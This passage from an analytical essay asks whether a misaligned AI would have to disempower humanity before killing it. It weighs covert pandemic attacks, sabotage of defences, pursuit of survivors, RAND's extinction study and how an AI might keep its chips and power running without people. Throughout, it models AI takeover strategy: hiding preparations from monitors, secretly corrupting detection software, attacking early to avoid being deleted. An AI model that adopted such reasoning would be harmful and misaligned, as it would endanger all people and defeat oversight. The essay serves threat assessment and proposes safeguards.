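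The sect attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Police raided its premises two days later, almost nine months after the Matsumoto attack, and arrested its leader, Shoko Asahara, in May. The two-day gap overstates how quickly police identified the attackers, because before the attack they already suspected the sect of other crimes and were planning to raid it.

Aum's first attack fits the argument about anonymous attackers well. The sect killed people in Matsumoto without first disarming the Japanese state, and it gained time because police were investigating the wrong man. Anonymity didn't prevent its later defeat, because the sect drew more attention by attacking again and had buildings that police could search and members they could arrest. Its two attacks also killed only around twenty people, so they don't show that anyone could stay anonymous while killing billions. Deaths on that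 scale would give investigators far more evidence and a far stronger reason to search, although the investigators would be falling ill too.

An AI's developer might also be slow to discover what its system had done, even if it controlled the servers. Suppose a company runs thousands of copies of an AI and keeps records of everything they do. If nobody has a reason to check a particular copy, its records could go unread for weeks. Even after someone read them, investigators would still have to connect them to an outbreak of disease.

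### Preparing longer without being noticed

An attacker that relies on secrecy also has to hide its preparations. *Extinction Attacks* describes the trade-off this creates for the AI. Because the AI has few opportunities to rehearse or test its attack, a weapon intended to kill billions might kill only hundreds of millions. More preparation makes such a failure less likely but gives people more opportunities to notice and intervene.

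Let *d* be the chance that people discover and stop the plan beforehand, and *w* the chance that the attack works if they don't. The overall chance of success is (1 − *d*) × *w*. With some invented figures:

| Preparation | Chance that people discover and stop it | Chance that it works otherwise | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5% | 20% | 19% |
| Moderate | 30% | 60% | 42% |
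| Long | 80% | 90% | 18% |

In this example, the AI does best with a moderate amount of preparation and still fails more often than it succeeds. Real figures might be quite different, since a much more capable AI might need few tests, and an AI with its own factories might prepare unseen for years. But more time to prepare doesn't automatically make a covert attack safer for the attacker.

A failed attack might set the AI back only a little or ruin its plans completely, depending on how many people it kills and how much people learn about who was responsible. In the essay's example, an attack kills 100 million people and everyone knows that the AI did it. People would probably shut the AI down and search every server in the world for its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A small attack that nobody traced might only make people more alert. The AI might be able to try again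 if it can hide a failed attack, but getting caught may end its only chance.

The essay considers what an AI could do instead, such as bargain with people, pursue its goals quietly on a small scale, or spend decades earning trust while people hand over more authority. None of these rules out a later attack. Gradual takeover is especially attractive because every increase in the AI's authority makes a later attack easier to carry out and harder to punish. A patient AI would therefore often have good reasons to disempower people first.

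These reasons make an early attack less attractive to some AIs, but they don't establish the order claim because they don't show that an AI *must* wait. An AI that thinks it has an 80% chance of gaining control by waiting would be unwise to accept the 42% chance in the table. But if it expects its developer to delete it next month, even 19% may look good.

*Extinction Attacks* also suggests ways to make early attacks less attractive. Governments could monitor the production and location of chips, which would make it harder for an AI to prepare on unmonitored hardware. They could also announce that they would delete any AI that attempted an attack, and show by their response to other disasters that they react strongly to global threats. Baliga and colleagues found that deterrence generally improves when a defender detects more attacks without any change in how easily it can identify the attackers,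 but can get worse if the additional attacks are especially hard to attribute. An alarm that alerted governments to an attack without helping them identify the attacker would be more useful for treating victims than for retaliating.

### Would defences make a hidden attack too risky?

In his July 2025 criticism of *AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin discusses what people could do even if they never identified the attacker. Kokotajlo (2025) republished the text in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it in a series of comments. Buterin accepts the scenario's fast timetable for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029.

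Buterin thinks that people in such a world could make it much harder for a disease to spread. He suggests that cleaner indoor air could reduce transmission by a factor of 4, that telling people quickly when they are infected could reduce it by a factor of 3, and that even a crude strengthening of the immune system in the airways could add a factor of 1.5. Together these give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18,

which falls within his overall estimate of a 10- to 20-fold reduction, "if not more". He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. Without immunity or other precautions, someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others on the usual estimates, and an outbreak dies out when that number falls below 1. A 20-fold reduction would bring it down to between 0.6 and 0.9, but a 10-fold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8. Buterin's claim about measles therefore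 needs something close to the top of his range.

The estimate also depends on how widely people adopt the measures. If half of all infections happened in places without better air, the 4-fold reduction in the other half would cut transmission by a factor of only 1.6 overall:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 4) = 1.6

The combined reduction would then be about 7-fold instead of 18-fold. Buterin offers his figures as rough guesses and admits that some of the measures may be unrealistic to deploy quickly. But he argues that if an AI could cover the countryside with factories by 2030, its rivals could put sensors and filters in buildings. The calculation also leaves out other weapons, such as tiny armed drones, though he thinks people could find separate defences against them.

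These measures would weaken the main advantage of a covert attack. An air filter works just as well when nobody knows who released the disease, or even that anyone did. Rapid genetic sequencing, another of Buterin's suggestions, could help people notice an unfamiliar pathogen before it reached most of the population. In Blagden's terms, this is deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, rather than deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation.

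Buterin does not expect a clean human victory, but he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI that already held a powerful position. This is plausible if failure would expose the AI to people who could still hurt it, or destroy the trust its position depends on. It is less plausible if the survivors would be powerless, since the AI could attack again. Consensus-1, which is already in charge, might treat a partial failure as a delay. An AI like U3 has more to fear from survivors but also less to lose, because it expects its rivals to overtake it anyway. Partial failure would most strongly deter an AI that was doing well by waiting and whose victims could still strike back.

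### Does Kokotajlo's reply concede the order claim?

Buterin says his defences would work only if three conditions held: local authorities outside the leading AI's control ran physical security, the AI could not disable all their defences at once by hacking, and it did not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wanted to defend themselves. Humanity would therefore still need much of its power to resist.

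Kokotajlo's main reply is that the conditions don't hold in *AI 2027* by the time the killing starts. The most advanced AIs are all misaligned by then. He also pictures them and their companies buying, merging with or defeating their competitors in 2028, though the scenario doesn't spell this out. So the systems that would design the new defences work for the attackers. They could put money into impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop an attack. Even if France protected its power grid from hacking, it would have to defeat a huge robot military that the American and Chinese economies had produced together. Kokotajlo concedes that the result might be more like a "messy war" than the scenario's quick biological attack, but he still expects people to lose.

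In the comments under Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson doubted that the AIs could sabotage so much without anyone noticing. He suggested that the company's staff could ask human experts and one of its AIs separately for the fifty most promising defences, and become suspicious if the AI kept leaving out good ideas. Kokotajlo thought that people would disagree too much about what the omissions meant. He compared the AIs with OpenAI, which does much less than it could to guard against concentrated power, yet the public doesn't agree that this proves bad intentions. Sabotage would still carry some risk for the AIs, but how much depends on whether the company's leaders still distrust them enough to run such tests, and in the scenario they mostly don't.

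Davidson also suggested that one misaligned AI might betray the others to humans in return for a deal. This would reveal who was behind a covert attack, but it would help only if someone with the power to act believed the informer. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, agreed that people should try to offer such deals but doubted that they would reliably prevent a takeover. Much more capable AIs might offer one another a larger share of the world than people would, and people might be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth.

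In his reply, Kokotajlo does put disempowerment first for the particular attack in *AI 2027*. Consensus-1 can overcome the defences because it and its predecessors already control the research, the factories and the weapons. Kokotajlo also accepts that a rival company with a friendly AI could, with careful preparation, defeat any particular kind of attack. An attacker facing such a rival would probably have to weaken or outwit the rival before it could safely start killing.

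But the reply doesn't commit Kokotajlo to the claim that every AI has to do this. He never says an AI without Consensus-1's control would be bound to fail, and in the same discussion he says he expects offence generally to beat defence where AI is concerned. An AI also wouldn't need to sabotage defences that didn't exist yet. If it attacked before governments had installed Buterin's sensors and filters, it might face little more than today's hospitals and public health agencies.

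An AI can also sabotage a defence while leaving most of humanity's power in place. Suppose an AI secretly corrupts the software that should detect a new disease, making people less likely to notice the attack in time, but controls no army and runs in data centres that people can still switch off. If someone discovered the sabotage on the first day of the attack, they could still shut the AI down, so humanity would not yet have lost its power to resist when the killing began. Kokotajlo's reply shows why an AI might have to defeat particular defences before it attacks, but the order claim would need an argument that it has to defeat all the others as well.

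## Would a hidden attack leave survivors who must then be defeated?

A covert attack could escape retaliation and still fall far short of extermination, because even a terrible disease would probably leave many survivors. An AI that wanted everyone dead would then have to find and kill them by other means. It might therefore be able to start the killing while humanity could still resist, but be unable to finish until humanity had lost that ability.

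### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove it by finding one convincing scenario.

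The researchers asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as success. They examined three threats: nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate.

The researchers reached their firmest conclusion about nuclear war, which they expected some people to survive and perhaps rebuild after. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, but people are too dispersed for the explosions to hit everyone. Even in the worst case, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland.

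The RAND researchers took disease more seriously. They thought an engineered outbreak could probably kill almost everyone it infected and could spread around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers' verdict that they could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

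The researchers think ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people would move to whatever places remained habitable, even the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. The researchers call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they add that it is unclear how an AI would help cause it.

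Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for an AI to kill everyone, but that it is "not absurd" to say one could. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times column, makes the RAND team sound more dismissive by claiming they thought people should probably rule these threats out. The column also quotes Vermeer's later remark that forecasts of extinction are better understood as "prophecies" because they rest on assumptions nobody can test. That is a fair objection to attaching probabilities to extinction, but it doesn't affect the more useful part of the RAND study, its account of what an attacker would need.

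According to the researchers, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means of launching weapons;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing;
- the ability to keep operating once its human maintainers are gone.

They concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. The list doesn't include commanding an army or a government, so it doesn't directly support the claim that disempowerment has to come first. The first item follows from the definition of extermination. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares argues that an AI with no ill will could make the world uninhabitable just by building more computers, but the resulting deaths would be by-products.

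### How many people a disease would leave alive

Vermeer gives the example of a disease that kills 99.99% of people. The world's population is about 8.3 billion, so the number left alive would be

8.3 billion × 0.0001 = 830,000

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. One forecasting tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. To get down to 5,000, the disease would have to kill

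1 − 5,000 / 8.3 billion ≈ 99.99994%

of the population. The difference between the two percentages looks tiny, but the second disease leaves 166 times fewer people alive.

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the tournament who said that the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people was perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI. Forecasts reflect the same doubt. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports a study in which superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people by the end of the century at 2.1%, and the chance of extinction at 0.38%. The ratio of these figures suggests they expected fewer than one in five such catastrophes to kill everyone. This is a rough calculation based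 on the judgements of people who had no relevant cases to learn from, so it shows how widely forecasters accept the argument about survivors but is weak evidence of whether the argument is right.

A single death rate also hides the difference between people who recover from a disease and people who never catch it. Let *N* be the world's population, *a* the share who become infected and *f* the share of infected people who die. The number of survivors is then

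*N*(1 − *a*) + *Na*(1 − *f*)

The survivors of a pandemic are the people who escape infection and those who recover. If the disease infects 99% of people and kills 99.99% of those it infects, about 820,000 people recover, but 83 million are never infected. Making the disease deadlier can reduce only the number who recover, so isolated communities are a much bigger obstacle to extermination than natural resistance.

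Isolation has worked against a real pandemic. Tonga closed its borders in March 2020 and recorded no case of Covid-19 until October 2021. But ships kept bringing it supplies, and they might stop coming in a pandemic that was killing almost everyone elsewhere. The communities best placed to survive would be those that could close themselves off early and grow their own food, such as some remote villages and island states.

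People who escaped the disease through isolation would also have better prospects than the same number who caught it and recovered. If one person in 10,000 recovered, a city of a million would have 100 people left and a town of 10,000 would have one, and many of them might never find each other. A community that kept the disease out would still have its families, tools, fields and teachers.

Even a population large enough to recover might die out later. The RAND researchers point out that the collapse of society would make people less able to withstand the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could still be high. An AI might hope for this and do nothing more, but it would be relying on chance, and it would have to act if the survivors did well.

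### The first strike, the collapse and the pursuit

Extermination by disease would probably have three stages. First, the disease would spread and kill most of the people it infected. Then organised society would collapse as the people who run power stations, hospitals and food deliveries fell ill or stayed at home. Finally, the attacker would hunt down the survivors. Vermeer likewise writes that full extinction would take "follow-up actions" after society had started to collapse.

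Secrecy helps an attacker most during the first strike, when it delays treatment and retaliation. It loses most of its value once people know a deadly disease is spreading, because they can protect themselves without knowing its source. A village that blocks its road is equally well protected whether the disease came from an AI, an enemy state or an accident.

The collapse would weaken people without further effort by the AI, but it might leave some dangerous survivors. Crews in submarines and staff in sealed command bunkers are among the people least likely to catch a disease, and some of them control nuclear weapons. For a few months, until their food ran out, people able to destroy a data centre could therefore be overrepresented among the survivors. An AI that revealed itself then would need enough force to defeat them or protection against their weapons.

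Pursuing survivors requires physical force in any case. A machine that attacks a village can't remain secret from the villagers, and any who escape may warn others. If radio and telephone networks had failed, the attacks might stay partly secret, because people on one island might not know what had happened on the next. An AI that still passed for a helper could also persuade some groups to let it in. But the more cautious groups would refuse, and it would have to attack them.

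These survivors would have no factories, few spare parts and hardly any way to coordinate, so any one group would be much easier to fight than a modern army. Reaching them all could still be hard. An invader can defeat a state by beating its forces in a few places and making its government surrender, but nobody can surrender on behalf of people in hiding. If 830,000 people were spread evenly over the Earth's land, there would be about one for every 180 square kilometres.

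Suppose instead that they lived in 415 communities of 2,000 people, and that the AI had a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance that it destroyed them all would be

0.99^415 ≈ 1.5%

On average, four communities would remain, with about 8,000 people between them, which by Vermeer's estimate could be enough to revive the species. The AI could search again. If each search independently had a 99% chance of destroying any remaining community, three searches would raise the chance of destroying them all above 99.9%. Real searches would not be independent, because the communities that escaped the first search would tend to be the best hidden, and their members would have learned to hide better.

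To kill every survivor, an AI would therefore need either almost perfect searches or the freedom to keep searching for years. If it has that freedom, nobody left can stop it, so humanity has lost its power to resist some time before the last person dies, and *L* falls clearly before *F*. But *L* could still come after *S*, because people might have been able to cripple the AI on the day it released the disease and lost that ability only as their societies fell apart.

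An AI pursuing survivors might use robots that humans had built. In a paper on robotics, RAND researchers warned that millions of robots in ordinary use could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, which would then not have to build an army before its first strike. But robots don't exist yet in such numbers. Scripps News pointed out in September 2026 that Elon Musk had repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling humanoid robots to consumers and was far from having them build one another. Captured robots would also need power and repairs after the people who provided both had died.

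An AI might avoid hunting people one by one in two ways. The RAND researchers suggest an attacker might combine methods, such as by using nuclear weapons against population centres that a disease had spared. This would lower the death rate the disease had to achieve, but do little against widely scattered people. AISafety.info suggests an AI might ignore remote survivors because they posed no threat, and that its growing industry would later make the Earth uninhabitable for them, for example by heating it. But this argument applies to a superintelligence with "uncontested control of the world", so here too humanity loses its power before the last people die.

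A more advanced weapon might make it unnecessary to pursue survivors. Soares told Scripps News that he worries less about an AI that takes over existing nuclear weapons than about one that "can start from almost nothing" and develop something more advanced. If a first strike with such a weapon reached every bunker and island at once, all three stages would happen together. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, calls appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He has a point, because nobody can calculate how many people would survive an unspecified weapon. But the RAND study can't rule out such a weapon, because it considered only three kinds of attack.

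### What each attack has to overcome beforehand

The RAND scenarios differ in how much an AI has to do before anyone dies. According to The Sociable, the researchers considered three ways an AI might cause nuclear weapons to be used. A government might deliberately give the AI a part in launch decisions, the AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain unauthorised control in the future, once safeguards had weakened. In each case the AI has to get round particular people or safeguards but doesn't have to defeat a country first. The safeguards are substantial. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet and meet much stricter engineering standards than ordinary software.

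A nuclear war would also use up many of the weapons that people might otherwise turn on the AI. It could therefore do much to disempower humanity, although the RAND researchers think it would not kill everyone.

The AI has to avoid human monitoring while it prepares the disease. The researchers say it would need either human assistance or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, finds it easy to imagine a much cleverer AI tricking someone into helping. Xing replies that laws, police work and supply chain controls already prevent most chemical weapons attacks, although information about the weapons is public. The AI would have to defeat or evade some of these checks before releasing the disease, but it would not have to disable any army until it met survivors who could fight.

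An attack using greenhouse gases is the strongest case for thinking that an AI would have to overcome people first. The AI would have to organise production on the scale of a global industry and, according to the RAND researchers, hide its intentions, its actions and their effects. An attack using a disease may have to stay secret for weeks, but this one would have to stay secret for much longer, while scientists were measuring the atmosphere and inspectors could visit the factories. An AI that could deceive all of them for that long would already have taken over much of humanity's ability to understand the world. It might have to control the monitoring agencies or the companies that owned the factories.

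Yet even here people might not have lost their power to resist. Suppose someone exposed the plot on the day of the first deaths, when the gases in the air were already enough to kill everyone eventually. Governments could still close the factories and destroy the AI's data centres, although it would be too late to save anyone. The AI would have needed to hide the plot from people, but not to take away their power to resist.

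The AI would also not need to pursue survivors, because the gases would go on heating the planet whatever the survivors did and wherever they hid. The Sociable's three minimum requirements for this scenario do not include operating without human maintainers. That seems right, since the heat would still kill the last people even if the AI broke down before they died. The researchers' conclusion that any AI lacking one of the four capabilities would fail therefore looks too strong for this case. It fits diseases better, because an AI using them would have to be still operating for the final stage.

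### The Rotterdam argument

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats of human extinction, replied that the RAND researchers had analysed the wrong problem by asking how an AI could kill everyone directly. It argued that those who seize power by force seldom kill all the people they want to rule. They show their strength and disable enough opponents to make the rest give up. It added that an AI in control could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

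The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. It puts the number of deaths at 1,150, after which the 9 million inhabitants of the Netherlands surrendered because they saw no point in further resistance. The deaths amounted to

1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

of the population. Vermeer's hypothetical disease kills 99.99% and still falls short of extinction, so the Observatory concludes that taking control requires far less than killing everyone.

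The bombing was only part of why the Dutch surrendered. Germany had invaded four days before the bombing on 14 May, and by then German tanks had reached the southern side of Rotterdam, paratroopers held the main bridges to the south, and the queen and her ministers had left for London. The Germans then threatened to bomb Utrecht as well. Including the more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the campaign raises the death toll to at least 0.035% of the population, which is still a tiny share. The main problem with the example is that the bombing worked because an army was already in the country to accept the surrender and enforce it. An AI with a deadly disease and no army could kill many more people than died in Rotterdam without gaining control of any city.

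The Dutch surrender did not end all resistance either. The government in exile kept its navy and merchant ships in the war, and Allied armies ended the occupation in 1945. This weakens the comparison less than it might seem to, because if all of humanity surrendered to an AI, there would be no allies abroad to rescue people.

The German occupation of the Netherlands supports the Observatory's other claim, that control makes killing easier. The Germans murdered about 100,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews living there. They found and deported them using Dutch population registers, police and railways that had served the same people before the surrender. An AI that controlled such institutions would have a great advantage over one that had to search forests and islands for people who had fled. It would have far fewer people to search for if it could count and confine people before they knew they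 were in danger.

Taking control may also require fewer abilities than extermination. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. According to Axios, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The RAND list also includes deception and access to physical systems. Only the RAND list includes surviving without human maintainers, as one would expect if an AI that ruled people could keep them working. But a journalist's short summary is weak evidence that taking control generally requires fewer abilities.

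The Observatory has good grounds for saying that control is the easier route to extermination for an AI that can get it, but that doesn't make control necessary. An AI that can't get control, or that is about to be discovered, may still attack without it. The RAND researchers found that killing everyone with a disease would be extremely difficult but said explicitly that they couldn't rule it out.

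### Killing enough people to win

The Observatory's argument also applies to an AI that begins with mass killing. Its first strike only has to leave the survivors too weak to stop the AI, which doesn't require killing everyone or even nearly everyone.

Suppose that "strength" is a single number for industrial and military capacity, and that people start out 1,000 times as strong as the AI. If the AI doubles its strength every year and human strength stays the same, it draws level after about ten years, since 2^10 is 1,024. Now suppose that an attack destroys 99% of human capacity and does the AI no harm. People are then only ten times as strong, and the AI catches up in a little over three years, because

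log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3

The attack has saved it more than six years and may also have removed the people most likely to discover and stop its growth during that time.

The AI's gain depends on how much of its own strength it loses. If it relies on the same power stations and factories as everyone else, and the attack also destroys 99% of the AI's capacity, people are still 1,000 times as strong as it is. It would again need ten years to catch up, assuming it can still double its strength every year, and the survivors would have a strong reason to look for it. The attack makes sense only if it hurts people much more than it hurts the AI, and Clymer's U3 relies on that difference.

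People could not quickly make up for large losses. If 90% of people died and the remaining 830 million grew by 2% a year, close to the fastest rate the world's population has ever reached, returning to 8.3 billion would take about 116 years. Industry can recover much faster than population, as it did in Germany and Japan after 1945, but both countries still had most of their people and received outside help. An AI that could build its own factories and copy its own workers could replace its losses without waiting for children to grow up.

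In the example, the survivors have a little over three years to identify and destroy the AI. If they fail, humanity loses its power to resist while hundreds of millions of people may still be alive. In that case, the first wave of killing has caused the disempowerment, and the AI can decide afterwards whether to kill the rest.

The RAND researchers' conclusion about nuclear war is much less reassuring about disempowerment than about extinction. A war that left a billion survivors would not exterminate humanity, but it might destroy the states, laboratories and armies best able to stop an AI, and give the AI the years it needed to overtake everyone else.

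## Can an AI outlive the people who keep its machines running?

A pandemic that caused the world's governments to collapse might give an AI the years it needed to overtake the survivors, but it would also kill the people who run the AI's power stations. AI Impacts bases its case against sudden extermination on AI's dependence on such people. Both sides in a conflict can lose, and if everyone died tomorrow, today's AI systems would soon stop working.

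Data centres draw electricity from grids that people operate and repair, using parts that people make. Chips also wear out, and making new ones takes a global supply chain with only a few firms at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten. Engineers learned it on the job, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. An AI that killed these people before it could do their work would destroy the system that sustains it, which AI Impacts calls a potential murder-suicide.

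### What has to work, and how soon

*Extinction Attacks* sorts the AI's tasks by deadline. Within hours or days, the AI would have to run power plants and maintain the grids its data centres use. Within weeks, months or at most a few years, it would have to replace the miners, chip makers, shippers and builders of electrical equipment, and produce new chips faster than the old ones failed. An AI that existed only as a chatbot could kill everyone, keep every data centre intact and still stop running within a few years.

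The electricity deadline is the shortest. Gas-fired power stations stop when their fuel supply is cut off, and data centres usually have enough fuel for their backup generators to run for a few days at most. An AI might prepare by getting its developer to build data centres with their own solar panels and batteries. *Extinction Attacks* therefore recommends keeping data centres on national grids, so that an AI could never be confident of surviving the loss of the grid's workers. It also suggests making the chip supply chain more reliant on human labour for the same reason.

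### How long the chips would last

AI Impacts estimates that a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI systems, lasts 5 to 7 years. Newer evidence suggests that many of these chips would last longer if something kept them cool and powered.

One of the longest records comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran for nearly seven years until 2019. Researchers have read it in very different ways. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes Titan's processors to have lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and so assumes a failure rate of about 0.3 a year. At that rate, the share that would fail within six years is

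1 − e^(−0.3 × 6) ≈ 83%

*SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of the same machine, counts far fewer failures. Of 19,319 processors, 1,127 failed in one of the two main ways and 3,093 in the other, about 22% in all. Some processors spent less than six years in the machine, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap. *GATE*'s average may leave out the processors that were still working when Titan shut down.

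Cooling made a big difference to how long Titan's processors lasted. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke finds that over 95% of the best-cooled third survived for three years. After six years, survival in that group ranged from just over 60% to above 90%, depending on how close a processor was to the cold air.

Newer chips have shorter records but rarely need replacing. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, gives figures for Delta, an American research cluster. Its operators replaced six cards in total, among 448 Nvidia A100s over 895 days and 608 of the later H100s over 146 days. The annual replacement rates were 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. But 146 days is too short to tell how many H100s will wear out in their eighth year, and many faults stop a chip without ruining it. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419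 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, also studied Delta, and projects that larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cope with failures.

Much lower estimates of a chip's life often refer to how long it stays valuable to a business. Fortune (2026) reports an argument that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, although the big technology companies spread its cost over five or six. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) shows that investors were still arguing about this in November 2026. An old chip can stop being profitable while it still works, and some stay profitable for a long time. CoreWeave has rented out A100s until 2029, nine years after their launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. An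 AI with no shareholders or competitors would care mainly whether its chips still ran.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes Project Natick, in which Microsoft ran servers in a sealed capsule under the sea for two years, with nobody able to enter. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, partly because nobody was there to knock cables loose. Software moved work from broken servers to healthy ones. However, such failures would probably add up over longer periods, according to the paper. People on land also still supplied the electricity.

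The AI Impacts figure is therefore reasonable, and perhaps too low, for a data centre that keeps its power and cooling. But people looked after most of these machines. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that Titan's processors went through three rounds of rework during the machine's life. If nobody looked after a data centre, its power supply would probably fail long before most of its chips did.

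### Could the AI solve the problem in advance?

AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out for itself how to run power stations and chip factories, but argues that it couldn't be confident of succeeding without practice. Robots with hands as good as ours would not be enough either, since most people have such hands and can't make a chip.

An AI could practise manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid before exterminating humanity, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice, because such work is much easier to see than hidden goals. This reply holds only if people would find the practice suspicious. A manufacturer that wanted cheaper chips might have an AI learn the work and describe it as automation.

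AI already does some of the work of maintaining data centres. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz et al., 2026) describes an AI system that Google uses to diagnose faults in its data-centre machines. The system has shortened quality checks on new hardware by 28.3% for graphics processors and 25.1% for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Diagnosing a fault is only part of a repair, and nothing suggests that this system is dangerous. But a later AI could learn the whole job in the same way, with its developer's encouragement, and people would see this happening without treating it as a warning.

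The AI might also keep skilled people alive and persuade or force them to work until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts objects that all the relevant workers, who live in many countries and have different loyalties, would need to cooperate. That seems much harder than winning over a small group the AI had chosen.

A reader who commented on the post agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but complained that AI Impacts never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks "obvious partial mitigations". The reader suggested imagining someone with as much influence as people might soon give an AI, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to help an AI keep running without humans. The comment doesn't answer the question, but a financial officer could stockpile spare parts, buy solar panels and robots,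 or pay retiring engineers to write down what they know, all of which would look like ordinary business.

An AI could also reduce its needs. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, suggests that AIs could distil themselves into smaller models that need less hardware. Suppose chips fail at a constant rate *λ* and the AI can manage with a fraction *m* of its original stock. The stock then lasts for

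*T* = ln(1/*m*) / *λ*

Even if chips fail at *GATE*'s pessimistic rate of 0.3 a year, an AI that needed half its chips could keep running for about 2.3 years, and one that needed only 1% could run for about 15. This assumes that the AI never replaces a broken chip, but can keep the working ones powered and cooled and move its work onto them. An AI that killed everyone would no longer need chips to serve customers, so it could plausibly manage with a small fraction of them.

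The AI can't shrink a chip factory in the same way. Making a thousand advanced chips takes much the same machines, pure materials and skills as making a million. A small reserve gives the AI time, but it still has to rebuild a very complicated industry before the reserve runs out.

### Robots and chip factories in 2026

In an essay from early 2026, Cotra proposes a milestone she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population, in which the AIs and their machines could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. This is more demanding than self-sufficiency as used here, because it requires growth as well as upkeep. The AIs would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, construct buildings and power stations, and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says current systems clearly can't do this.

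In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, discuss the shortcomings of humanoid robots. Cotra understands that manufacturers are producing thousands or tens of thousands of them, but says they are not very useful yet. She thinks the main problem is software. Lee thinks their bodies are a problem too, especially their hands, which lack a person's sense of touch and fine control. He also stresses durability, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week could not replace someone who can work for decades.

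Chip factories are harder to judge. Lee expects that machines already do most of the routine work and that people stay mainly to fix what goes wrong, but he says he doesn't know the industry well. If every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much depends on knowing which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies could train AIs on this knowledge, or that more general AIs could rediscover it by experiment.

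Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count how many people could die without affecting the AIs. Without such a count, she guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. Both are well informed, but their estimate is an impression and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Cotra and Lee disagree much more about the future. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty. Part of the dispute is about the last 1% of each job. Lee expects companies to automate almost everything with specialised machines and keep a few people to carry parts and climb telephone poles, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do every task. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the remaining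 tasks as well.

A company has little reason to automate the last 1% of its work, but an AI that plans to kill everyone has to. If the AI relies on a mine in Chile that needs one person on site to free a jammed conveyor, it depends on that person, no matter how many robots work there. Cotra mentions that a superintelligent AI could do without robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might take decades.

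### Does an AI that runs the economy already rule?

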